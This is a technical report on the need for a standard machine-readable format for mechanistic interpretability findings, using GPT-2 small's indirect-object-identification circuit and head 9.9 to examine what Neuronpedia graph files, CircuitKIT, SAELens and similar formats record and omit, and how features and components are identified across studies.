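# A standard machine-readable format for interpretability findings: what it must record, combine and answer

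## What interpretability findings are and why they are hard to combine

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies the internal computations by which neural networks produce their outputs. Ordinary testing examines only the outputs. Interpretability researchers report what individual parts of a network respond to and what those parts cause. A finding is a claim of this kind together with the analysis that supports it. For example, researchers might claim that one unit in an image classifier responds to dogs, or that a few units in a language model copy a name from earlier in the sentence.

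These findings accumulate in incompatible formats. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes selectivity tables, circuit diagrams and feature lists that stay in the notebooks of the study that produced them, where nobody can combine them with other results or query them in ordinary language. The proposed remedy is a shared type of machine-readable record that holds one finding. A schema, or set of rules, would fix which fields a record has, what type of value each field holds, and which fields an author must fill in.

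### The parts of a network that findings are about

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers and transforms them, layer by layer, into an output. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations, and a neuron is one position in such a list.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer contains attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which take the residual stream as input and add their results back to it. Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, then carries over information mainly from the tokens with high weights, which it is said to "attend" to. MLPs transform the information at one token at a time. Because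 heads and MLPs only add to the stream, its content at any layer equals the token's initial encoding plus the sum of all earlier contributions from heads and MLPs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this additive structure as central because it lets an analyst split a computation into contributions from individual heads and MLPs.

Neurons are awkward units of analysis because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that fires for both cats and cars. The best-known explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature here is a direction in the space of activations that stands for one property of the input or output. A space of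 n dimensions has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n.

Researchers have studied superposition in a toy model that compresses a vector of features x into a shorter vector h = Wx and then rebuilds it as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. With five features and two dimensions, the network represents more of the features as each becomes rarer, because rare features seldom interfere with each other. Whether large language models work like this is less settled. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis, and cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons to give each feature its own.

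A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to undo the overlap. It encodes an activation h as a long list z of mostly zeros, then uses a decoder D to rebuild h from z. Training minimises ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second penalises large or numerous nonzero entries in z. Each position in z counts as one feature, and an autoencoder's features together make up its dictionary. A transcoder also uses a sparse list, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so its features describe what the MLP does.

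However, a dictionary works poorly as a fixed inventory of the model. Barez and colleagues report that autoencoders differing only in random seed often share fewer than half of their features. A feature number is therefore meaningless without the name of its dictionary.

A component is anything a finding can be about, such as a neuron, an attention head, a feature or a filter in an image network. A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that a researcher claims carries out some behaviour. It is a subgraph of the model's computation, and its nodes may be whole attention heads or, as in the attribution graphs of recent tools, single features.

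### What ablation and activation patching measure

Observing a component shows what it responds to, but not whether the model uses it. Testing that requires an intervention, in which a researcher deliberately changes the component's activation and checks the output.

Ablation removes a component by setting its activation to zero or to an average value. The resulting loss of performance shows how much the model depended on that component with the rest of the network still running. Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the one it had on a different input. If the two inputs differ only in the names of the people involved, the change in output reflects what the component carries about names. The effect is M(normal run) − M(run with the replaced activation), where M is a score such as the model's preference for the right answer. Path patching replaces the activation only along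 chosen connections, which separates a component's direct effect from its effect through other components.

### Head 9.9 in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small is a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) placed it orders of magnitude below the leading models of the time in size, and the gap has since widened. It is a useful example because the paper traced one of its circuits from input to output in unusual detail, and many later studies have re-examined the same heads.

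The behaviour is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". It can do this by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues score the model by logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A logit is the raw score that a model gives each candidate token before converting scores into probabilities. The logit difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences. The model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time and gave the right name a mean probability of 49%.

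The circuit they propose has 26 heads in seven classes. "9.9" means layer 9, head 9, with both counts starting from zero.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Give the same signal by another route, through the previous token heads |
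| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers away from "John" (the subject, S) |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Push the output away from the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Affect the output mainly once the name movers are gone |

Several experiments support calling head 9.9 a name mover. Wang and colleagues first used path patching on the direct path from each head to the logits, replacing its activations with those from matching sentences about three unrelated people. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 caused a large drop in logit difference. These heads gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59, and the more they attended to a name, the more strongly their output pointed towards it (a correlation above 0.81). To test whether the heads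 copy names in general, the researchers computed what each would output if it attended perfectly to a given name, and checked whether that name was among the top five predictions. It was in over 95% of cases for each of the three heads, compared with under 20% for an average head.

Then they removed all three name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over their work. These other heads became the "backup" class. A record that kept only 9.9's large direct effect on the answer, or only the small effect of removing all three name movers, would mislead.

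The evidence for the whole circuit is also mixed. Faithfulness is how closely a circuit matches what the network computes, as measured by a stated test. Here the test was to run the circuit with every other head held at its average activation. The circuit alone reached 87% of the model's logit difference. But a search for cases where the circuit and model disagree found sets of heads whose removal left their logit differences as much as 3.09 apart, nearly the size of the effect under study.

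### The same finding as a row, a figure and a sentence

In an appendix of the IOI paper, head 9.9 has this row:

| Head | Class | Heads removed | Logit difference after removal | Before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 9) | Name Mover | [(9, 9)] | 2.26 | 2.62 |

A program can read that row easily, but the row doesn't record that head 9.9 was removed inside the isolated circuit. A reader could therefore mistake the gap of 0.36 for the effect of removing 9.9 from GPT-2 small. The row is also inconsistent with the paper's text. Since 9.9 is the only head removed, the "before" value should be the score of the complete circuit. According to the text, that score is 0.46 below the model's 3.56, or about 3.10. The two numbers may come from different samples of sentences or different versions of the circuit (the conference abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* counts 28 heads, not 26), but the row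 has no field for either.

The figure for the path-patching experiment shows every head at once. A reader can immediately see that few heads matter and that two of them, 10.7 and 11.10, have the opposite effect to the rest, which no single row could show. But the figure shows values as colours, so readers cannot get the exact numbers and software cannot search them.

Written as a sentence, the finding becomes "Head 9.9 attends to the indirect object and copies it to the output." Anybody can understand this and a search engine can retrieve it, but it omits the numbers, the comparison sentences and the backup heads. Someone who puts a number back in can also easily make a small attribution error. For example, 0.59 is an average over the name movers, but a careless summary would report it as a measurement of 9.9.

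### Why two studies of one task do not add up

Barez and colleagues complain that interpretability methods use incompatible metrics, and they cite a 2026 call by Lan and co-authors for a shared platform to track claims across papers. This problem arises even when the model and task are held fixed, as in work on the IOI task.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, ran GPT-2 small on 300 IOI prompts and found an accuracy of 79.7%. This measures something different from the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues reported, so the lower figure is not a failed replication. Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted a success only when the first word the model produced was exactly the right name, whereas Wang and colleagues checked which of two names scored higher. A continuation that uses neither name fails the first test but can pass the second. Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe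 their figure as within the range that the earlier paper reported, but that paper's headline measures are a two-way comparison and a mean probability, not exact-match scores.

The components differ as well. Moghadasi and Ghaderi looked for sparse-autoencoder features in the residual stream at the input to layer 8 that fired more on failed prompts. The strongest was feature 17,491. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of such features, gives it an automatically written label (a description of what a component responds to or causes) about cryptographic keys, with a quality score of 96 out of 100. In these prompts the feature fired almost only when the object changing hands was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of those 45 prompts and on 19 of the other 255. But removing the feature did not help (accuracy on the "keys" prompts went from 6.7% to 4.4%), and when Moghadasi and Ghaderi drew the prompts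 afresh with five random seeds, it ranked first only once. The behavioural effect therefore held up, but thetests did not support the explanation that a cryptography feature disrupts name identification. A shared record would need to keep the effect separate from the explanation. It would also need to record how feature 17,491 relates to head 9.9, one layer further on, which neither paper's format does.

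Papers also use different names for the same components. *Copy Suppression* (2023) explains the IOI circuit's negative name movers as performing copy suppression, so a search for one term misses work that uses only the other. Similar heads can also behave differently in different models. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reproduces the IOI circuit in the larger GPT-2 medium and finds one active negative head, 19.1. This head attends only to the second mention of the subject and demotes that name, whereas the negative heads in GPT-2 small attend to all the names. Each author currently has to judge alone whether such heads should share a class name.

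### Two uses for a shared record

The first use is composition, which means joining records from separate analyses into a larger claim that researchers can then test. Answering two questions from the IOI literature would involve this.

- When the name movers go, how much of the recovery comes from the negative heads easing off? Wang and colleagues measured the recovery. *Copy Suppression* supplies a mechanism: with less copying of "Mary" upstream, the negative heads attend to "Mary" less and so suppress it less.
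- Does head 19.1 in GPT-2 medium play the same part as 10.7 or 11.10 in GPT-2 small?

The second use is querying in natural language. Chouman and colleagues give the example of a practitioner who asks which filters of an image classifier encode "dog", and what would happen if she amplified them. The statistics exist, but she has nowhere to put the question. For GPT-2 small the equivalents might be:

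- What does head 9.9 do, and what is the evidence?
- Which heads copy names, and what happens to the answer if I switch them off?

A user may name a component to find its properties, or name a property to find the components that have it. Chouman and colleagues argue that these queries need different kinds of search, because search by meaning handles arbitrary identifiers badly and exact matching fails on concepts. Their own type of record, the Manifestation Unit, therefore supports both kinds of search.

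Chatbots already answer such questions from memory, with mixed results. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer by GPT-5 about the IOI circuit that gets the outline right but credits the work to Anthropic instead of researchers at Redwood Research and Berkeley. The answer also gives head 5.8 as a standard example of an induction head, but Wang and colleagues call it a "fuzzy" one, with attention weights below 0.1 where a proper induction head would attend strongly. An answer that drew on records could at least show where each statement came from.

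### Three aims that pull against each other

Expressiveness is the range of findings that a schema can represent. Standardisation is how far records by different authors share fields, types and vocabulary, so that a program can compare them. Fidelity is how much of the underlying analysis the record preserves.

The backup name movers show how the first two conflict. Wang and colleagues found that four of the eight behave much like ordinary name movers, two attend equally to both names, and two attend mainly to the subject. A fixed vocabulary with the single term "backup name mover" would produce eight matching records and erase those differences. A free-text field would preserve them, but the records would no longer match if one author wrote "name mover" and another wrote "copying head".

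Recording findings in full detail makes them harder to fit into one schema. To report the 5% result fully, a record must state which heads the researchers removed, what they replaced them with, which sentences they averaged over, and whether they worked in the full model or in the isolated circuit. If the schema requires all of this, a study that never ran an ablation cannot comply. If the fields are optional, two records about the same head may share almost no filled fields. Different kinds of component also need different fields. A feature's record must name its dictionary, which a head doesn't have, and attention weights apply to heads but not to features or neurons.

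## What the file formats in use record and leave out

Interpretability researchers already share some results as structured files. The closest to a common format is the schema for attribution graphs in Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators*. An attribution graph shows the features active on one prompt, with weights that estimate how much each feature contributes directly to the others and to the model's output. The files are in JSON, a text format of named values. The schema is written in JSON Schema, a language for specifying which names a file must contain and the type of each value.

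Neuronpedia based the schema on data formats from the AI company Anthropic, as Lin explains in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (2025). Researchers can paste a file into a validator that lists its errors and missing fields. By June 2025 users had generated almost 5,000 graphs on the site, and researchers from Goodfire and EleutherAI had contributed graphs of other models.

### What a link weight measures

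Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the method at Anthropic. They first train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features take their input from the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The feature activations at layer ℓ are

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

where x^ℓ is the residual stream and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. The approximate MLP output is the sum of contributions from that layer and the earlier ones:

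ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{ℓ′≤ℓ} W_dec^{ℓ′→ℓ} a^{ℓ′}

Substituting these approximations for the real MLPs gives a "replacement model". With their largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on only half of a set of prompts that excluded very easy predictions.

For a single prompt, the researchers can close this gap. They add back the difference between the real and approximate MLP outputs as an error term, and they hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values for that prompt. The outputs then match exactly, and the input to each feature becomes a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the graph.

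The graph has four types of node: active features, token embeddings (the initial encodings of the tokens), error terms and candidate output tokens. The link from feature s to feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s, and w is the change in t's input per unit of that activation. For example, a feature with activation 5 and w = 0.4 contributes 2. Adding up the weights of all the links into a feature gives its input before the threshold.

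A link weight therefore describes the replacement model on one prompt. The original model might reach the same output by a different mechanism. To check for this, Ameisen and colleagues perturb features in the original model and compare the changes with the graph's predictions. They report general qualitative agreement, with some deviations.

Because attention is held fixed, the graph also records what information an attention head moved from a token, but not why the head attended to that token. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The word "National" has very little influence in the graph, and the researchers suspect that it acts mainly by changing where heads attend.

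A full graph can have millions of links even for a short prompt, so the algorithm's last step is to prune it, keeping the nodes and links that most influence the output. Ameisen and colleagues' default settings typically remove nine in ten nodes and lose about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains.

### Required and optional fields

Every graph file must have four parts.

| Part | Required fields | Optional fields |
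|---|---|---|
| `metadata` | `slug` (a short name), `scan` (the model), `prompt`, `prompt_tokens` | Where to find the features, creator, date, description, source addresses, generator name and version, generation settings, pruning thresholds |
| `nodes` | `node_id`, `feature`, `layer`, `ctx_idx` (token position), `feature_type`, `jsNodeId` (a second identifier), `clerp` (the label) | `activation`, `influence`, attention-tracing results |
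| `links` | `source`, `target`, `weight` | None |
| `qParams` (the saved view) | None | Pinned nodes, groups of nodes, link display, last node clicked, layout |

In the schema's sample values, a link with weight 12.96 runs from `E_2_0`, a token embedding, to `0_253_1`, feature 253 in layer 0 at token position 1. This means the embedding adds 12.96 to that feature's input.

The most serious omission from the required fields is the dictionary. In Neuronpedia, `scan` identifies only the model, and the dictionary's name or address goes in optional fields. PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page, for a package built from a fork of the main library for making these graphs, lists three sets of transcoders for the model Gemma 2 2B alone. A graph made with any of them could pass validation with only `gemma-2-2b` to identify it.

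A reader needs the pruning thresholds to tell whether a link is missing from a file because its effect was negligible or because the author chose a strict threshold. The package's default for links is 0.98, which keeps enough links to account for 98% of the total influence, but the worked example in *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) uses 0.95. Two graphs of the same prompt may differ only because their thresholds differ, and neither file has to include the setting.

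It's also odd that activations are optional. A link weight combines the source's activation with the strength of the connection, so a reader without the activation can't separate the two. A weak connection from a very active feature looks the same as a strong connection from a barely active one.

Even the required fields allow a lot of variation. `feature_type` accepts any text, so "cross layer transcoder" and "CLT" both pass, although a program would treat them as different types. `layer` can be text or a number. JSON Schema by itself also can't check that a link's source and target appear among the nodes, so a file can have the right structure and pass validation without being usable.

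The label field, `clerp`, is mandatory but may be empty, and no other field records who or what wrote the label. Different labelling methods can give the same feature considerably different meanings. In Lin's example, an older method labelled a feature "citation numbers" and a newer one labelled it "say 8".

### The researcher's interpretation sits in the saved view

A pruned graph still contains hundreds of nodes, too many to read as an explanation. Researchers therefore pin the nodes they think matter and group similar ones into labelled "supernodes". This is slow to do by hand, so *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses a language model to do it. The labelled graph is much closer to a finding than the raw graph, because it contains somebody's claim about which parts do what.

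In the schema, however, this claim belongs to `qParams`, along with the last node the user clicked. The `supernodes` field is a list with no rules about its contents. Hanna and colleagues' interface goes further and stores all the information about the circuit in the page's URL. This makes a view easy to share, and programs can extract the pinned nodes from the URL. But it means the schema hardly specifies the researcher's conclusion, though it specifies the machine's output in detail.

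### No place for interventions, confidence or wider scope

No field can hold the result of an intervention, although this information would not be hard to structure. In Hanna and colleagues' library, an intervention is four values. For example, (8, 3, 3829, 5.0) sets feature 3829, in layer 8 at token position 3, to 5.0. The library then returns the new logits and activations. An author who wants to keep these with the graph could write them into the free-text description. They could also add their own field, since JSON Schema permits extra fields unless a schema forbids them and this one doesn't, but other people's software would have no way to interpret that field.

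The schema has no field for confidence. `weight` and `influence` measure the size of an effect in the replacement model, which is little evidence of whether the original model works that way. The error nodes are a partial substitute. Hanna and colleagues warn that a graph may miss important mechanisms if much of its flow starts at these nodes. A program could estimate that share from the file, although pruning might already have removed some of the links it needs, and the schema has no field for the resulting score.

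Each graph covers a single prompt, because the `prompt` field holds one piece of text. A claim about the IOI task in general would need many graphs, since GPT-2 small's circuit changes with the order of the two names, as *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr et al., 2026) found. The schema has no way to group those graphs or to state the claim they jointly support.

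Head 9.9, the name mover, would be especially hard to record. Attention heads aren't nodes in these graphs, and their effects are included only as part of the link weights. An author could set `feature_type` to "attention head", but would still have nowhere to record the effect of removing the head or the sentences used to produce the replacement activations.

### Later fields for attention

Neuronpedia has since extended the schema to cover part of what the original method leaves out. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes how the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University uses a technique it calls Low-Rank Sparse Attention (LORSA) to add attention features to the graph alongside the transcoder features. At that point Neuronpedia could generate such graphs for one model, Qwen3-1.7B.

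Besides a new node type, the extension needs a way to record contributions that exist only for a pair of nodes. An attention weight depends jointly on a query from the position that receives information and a key from the position that supplies it. A link can't represent this joint contribution because it has one source and one target. The schema therefore lets each LORSA node carry "QK tracing" results, which include triples of a query node, a key node and the size of their joint contribution. Separate lists give the largest contributions from individual query nodes and key nodes. Pruning may remove some of these nodes from the graph, so a top-level field, `qk_only_nodes`, keeps their descriptions. Another optional field names the LORSA dictionary, which may differ from the one for the transcoders.

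All of the new fields are optional, so a file without them remains valid. This is a sensible way to extend a format, but when a LORSA node has no tracing results, no field records why. The author might never have run the tracing. The schema has the version number 1.0.0, but graph files have no field for the version they follow. The schema also declares an older edition of JSON Schema, draft-07, but uses a keyword from a later edition to specify the types inside each triple. Software that follows draft-07 strictly would check that each triple has three entries, but not their types.

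### Files and databases for single features

Neuronpedia has a second, much smaller schema for feature details, with one file per feature. Each file must contain the feature's index and text examples grouped by activation strength into bands. Each example has a list of tokens and a list of activations. The file can also include the output tokens that the feature most promotes and most suppresses, but only as words, without the sizes of the effects.

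The examples are useful evidence because they can come from several bands, which lets a reader check whether a label fits the weaker activations as well as the strongest. But the schema has no field for the model, the dictionary, the label or the source of the texts. A feature's identity depends on where its file is stored. The graph gives a base web address, and Neuronpedia adds the feature number to find a file such as `1234.json`. (With Neuronpedia's own feature pages, the number has to encode the layer too.) Anyone who downloads that file and moves it can no longer tell which feature it describes.

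SAELens, one of the libraries that Hanna and colleagues list for training dictionaries, saves a configuration file with each dictionary. The file describes the dictionary as a whole, including the model and the place in the model whose activations the dictionary encodes, but contains no claims about individual features. Together, a SAELens configuration and a feature-details file would identify a feature and supply some evidence about it, provided that somebody recorded which configuration goes with which file.

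Neuronpedia's database makes this kind of join for its users. Neuronpedia's *API and Exports* describes an interface that programs can use to request features, explanations and activations, plus bulk downloads for some autoencoders. Lin (2025) reports in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that in March 2025 the public data came to more than 4 terabytes and included over 60 million features and 50 million explanations across 11 models. Lin also says that the database's structure had been changing significantly from week to week, and promises to be more careful now that other people run copies.

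The scale is encouraging for standardisation, but the entries are about features, which are narrower than findings. For example, the database holds a label for feature 17,491, the supposed cryptography feature, but has no obvious place for what Moghadasi and Ghaderi found in their tests on failed IOI prompts.

### CircuitKIT separates the circuit from its tests

CircuitKIT is a software library for finding circuits, testing them and using them to modify models. Its central object, `CircuitScores`, comes closer to a general record. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, list its contents:

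- the task and the model
- the algorithm that found the circuit, with its configuration
- whether the scores are for nodes (whole heads and MLPs) or for neurons
- a score for each component

The library saves the object as a PyTorch file and can also convert it to JSON. The object can record head 9.9 as a component with a score, but it has no field for a role label such as "name mover".

Thirteen algorithms can produce this object, so the same field holds quantities with different meanings. One of them, edge attribution patching, scores a connection from u to v as

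s(u→v) = (x_u − x′_u)ᵀ ∂L/∂x_v

Here x_u and x′_u are the activations of u on the normal and the contrasting prompt, and the second factor measures how sensitive the task score L is to the input of v. The result estimates how much patching the connection would change the task score. A Neuronpedia link weight of the same size would instead measure a contribution to one feature's input. Some other CircuitKIT algorithms learn which components to keep, and others split activations into relevant and irrelevant parts.

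These differences affect the resulting circuit. Seth and colleagues ran six algorithms on IOI in GPT-2 small and compared the 15 top-scoring components from each with 15 heads from the published circuit. One algorithm recovered two thirds of the heads. Another recovered none, yet it scored 0.89 and 1.00 on two tests of faithfulness. All six results have the same format, but a program that merged them without accounting for the algorithm would produce a meaningless result.

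"Neuron" is ambiguous in a similar way. By default, CircuitKIT scores an MLP where it connects to the residual stream, so a "neuron" is one dimension of that stream. With a different setting, it is a hidden unit inside the MLP, which is what most researchers mean by "neuron". A record has to include this setting so that readers know what its neuron numbers refer to.

Test results go into a second object, the `FaithfulnessReport`. Both of the main tests use the same formula:

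F = (y_circuit − y_contrast) / (y_normal − y_contrast)

The y values are task scores for the circuit alone, the full model on the contrasting prompts, and the full model on the normal prompts. A circuit that fully recovers the behaviour scores 1. One test patches activations from the contrasting prompts into the network outside the circuit, and the other ablates that part of the network.

The choice of test can reverse the conclusion. For a circuit behind one model's refusal of harmful requests, Seth and colleagues measured 0.85 on the first test and −2.61 on the second. In isolation, the circuit favoured compliance more than the full model does on harmless requests. They deliberately report negative values because a field limited to values from 0 to 1 would have stored the second score as zero and hidden the reversal.

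Keeping tests apart from the circuit lets researchers add new ones without altering the original record. It also requires a reliable link between the two, and this is a weak point. CircuitKIT files each report under the task, model and algorithm. But Seth and colleagues' paper contains two sets of results for the same combination of IOI, GPT-2 small and the same algorithm (EAP-IG):

| Example in the paper | Patching test | Ablation test |
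|---|---|---|
| Sample summary | 0.970 | 0.332 |
| Comparison of algorithms | 1.000 | 0.698 |

The likely explanation is circuit size. The sample circuit has 46 components, whereas the comparison removed 30% of the model's 156 heads and MLPs, which would leave about 109. Those three fields aren't enough to tell the runs apart, so a report needs an identifier for the exact circuit tested.

### GraphML files and benchmark submissions

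Franco and colleagues use GraphML, a general graph format that allows custom properties on nodes and edges. Their method, ACC++, finds the signals that make an attention head attend to a particular token. It removes candidate signals from the calculation until the attention weight falls below a threshold, then selects the signals it removed. Each file covers one prompt. The nodes include heads and MLPs, and each edge has a raw weight, an attention weight and the directions in activation space that define the signal.

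This suits head 9.9 better than Neuronpedia's format does. For one sentence, the trace shows head 8.6 sending head 9.9 a signal labeled "the second element in a parallel pair or sequence", but the labels come from a separate output, which the viewer combines with the graph. GraphML also permits any property names, so two research groups could produce valid files with no properties in common.

MIB, a benchmark from 2025, has a narrower purpose, which Seth and colleagues describe as ranking discovery methods on a fixed set of tasks. Entrants submit circuits, or importance scores for parts of the network, and the benchmark supplies the data and the tests. A submission can be brief because the benchmark already defines the task and the measure of success. The same file would be hard to interpret outside the benchmark unless it included those details.

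### interp-engine standardises analyses, not records

In August 2026 Neuronpedia released interp-engine, the software it uses for its own analyses. The announcement, *Introducing* (Lin, 2026), lists standardisation among the software's main goals. The software offers 34 standard "hook points", places where a researcher can read or change activations. These are the same for every model architecture, which makes it easier to run one analysis on several models. The announcement describes no format for recording what the analysis finds.

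It could still help with records, because a shared list of hook points is a ready-made vocabulary for where a measurement was taken and would resolve ambiguities like CircuitKIT's two kinds of neuron. Lin also reports that checks on more than 50 models uncovered incorrect outputs in other engines, some of which the team helped to fix. This is a good reason to make the software version a required field, because without it nobody can work out which older results a bug affected.

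The table compares the formats. None of them has a documented field for an author's confidence in a finding.

| Format | Components | Label | Measurements | Intervention or test results | Scope | Provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia graph | Features; dictionary optional | Required, may be empty | Link weights; activations optional | None | One prompt | Model required; software version and pruning optional |
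| Neuronpedia feature details | One feature number | None | Activations on examples | None | Texts of unstated origin | None |
| Neuronpedia API and exports | Features | Explanations | Activations | None described | Individual features | Metadata |
| SAELens configuration | A whole dictionary | None | None | None | One dictionary | Model and location |
| `CircuitScores` | Heads, MLPs or neurons | None | Component scores | In a separate report | One task | Model, algorithm and configuration |
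| `FaithfulnessReport` | A whole circuit | None | None per component | Six core tests | One task, or two for the transfer test | Model, task and algorithm |
| ACC++ GraphML | Heads, MLPs, embeddings and the signals between them | In a separate output | Raw and attention weights | None described | One prompt | None described |
| MIB submission | Parts of a circuit | None | Importance scores, if supplied | Measured by the benchmark | One benchmark task | Mostly fixed by the benchmark |

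## Naming a component so that two studies can refer to the same one

Before a program can combine two records, it must determine whether they are about the same component. Names that look precise are often ambiguous. For example, a paper might report a result for "feature 46 in layer 8 of GPT-2 small". One dictionary for that layer on Neuronpedia has 3,072 features, and its feature 46 is labelled 'numerical identifiers or codes such as "id" or "Id."'. Neuronpedia's *8-RES_FS768-JB* describes another dictionary for the same layer, with only 768 features, and there is no reason to expect its feature 46 to be the same. The sample code for the SAELens library loads a third dictionary for layer 8.

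### What an identifier has to fix

| Part | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | One exact release of GPT-2 small | Different versions of a model use the same layer and neuron numbers |
| Location | `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre`, the residual stream entering layer 8 | "Layer 8" could mean its input or its output |
| Basis or dictionary | `8-res_fs3072-jb` | One number refers to unrelated features |
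| Index | 46 | A reader who counts from one, not zero, looks up the wrong entry |
| Normalisation | The factor that rescales activations before encoding | Nobody can compare activation strengths or repeat an intervention |

Even a single paper can involve two sets of weights. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the base version of Llama 3.1 8B for some experiments and the chat-tuned version for others. Both have a neuron 8,079 in layer 23, but a finding about one may not hold for the other. A publisher might also replace the files behind a model's name, so a checksum of the weights would be safer than the name alone.

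Conventions for location vary too. The GPT-2 dictionaries above encode the residual stream before layer 8, whereas Hugging Face's *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders* describes dictionaries for the stream after each layer, and has to define "layer L". A program can't always recover the location from a dictionary's name because, according to SAELens, its dictionary identifiers are not always locations.

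A record that includes an activation strength, such as an instruction to set a feature to 5.0, is incomplete without the scale factor used in normalisation. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, subtracts the average activation and divides by a scale factor α before encoding. A feature with activation z and a unit-length decoder direction d then contributes αzd to the network. An activation of 5 therefore adds a vector of length 5 if α is 1 and length 10 if α is 2.

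Neuronpedia has a compact identifier that covers much of this: the model, an @ sign, the dictionary, a colon and the index. The feature with the "id" label would be `gpt2-small@8-res_fs3072-jb:46`. The dictionary's page supplies other details, as when Neuronpedia's *2-RES-JB* lists the location, number of features and training text for a dictionary at layer 2. Relying on the page works as long as it stays available and unchanged, but the identifier has no place for a version of the model or the dictionary.

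### Packing a layer and an index into one number

Neuronpedia's graph files use a different system. If a graph relies on Neuronpedia's own feature pages, Neuronpedia requires the `feature` field to combine the layer L and the index i into one integer:

feature = (L + i)(L + i + 1)/2 + i

This is Cantor pairing, which gives every pair of non-negative integers its own number. For feature 253 in layer 5, the result is 258 × 259/2 + 253 = 33,411 + 253 = 33,664.

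To reverse it, a program finds the largest w for which w(w + 1)/2 is at most 33,664. Here w is 258, because 259 would give 33,670. Subtracting 33,411 from 33,664 leaves the index, 253, and subtracting that from 258 leaves the layer, 5.

The integer doesn't identify the model or the dictionary, which the file records in separate fields. The number 33,664 could therefore refer to a feature in any set of dictionaries that has a layer 5 and at least 254 features per layer.

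A subtler problem is that a program can mistake an ordinary index for a paired one, because both are integers. In the schema's sample values, `feature` is 253 for a node in layer 0, but under the pairing rule it should be 32,384. A program that unpacked 253 would get feature 0 in layer 22. The sample model, Gemma 2 2B, has a layer 22, so the program would fetch the wrong feature without raising an error. It could catch the mistake by comparing the result with the separate `layer` field, but a new standard would do better to store the layer and the index separately.

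### Why a feature has no identity outside its dictionary

Head 9.9 is part of GPT-2 small, so anyone who downloads the weights gets the same head with the same number. A feature, however, belongs to a particular dictionary, and training the dictionary again produces a different list of features.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much the learned features differ. They trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the random seed for their starting weights differed. The order of features in an autoencoder is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They did this separately for the encoder vectors, which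 determine when features fire, and the decoder vectors, which determine what features add to the reconstruction.

A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of features qualified. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per dictionary, the figure was 30%. Across nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

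A feature can have an accurate label without being reproducible. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 for accuracy. But its best available match in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words.

Shared seeds can also make dictionaries look more alike. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that every dictionary in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They suspect this helped another group match features across those dictionaries. A dictionary's record should therefore include its seed.

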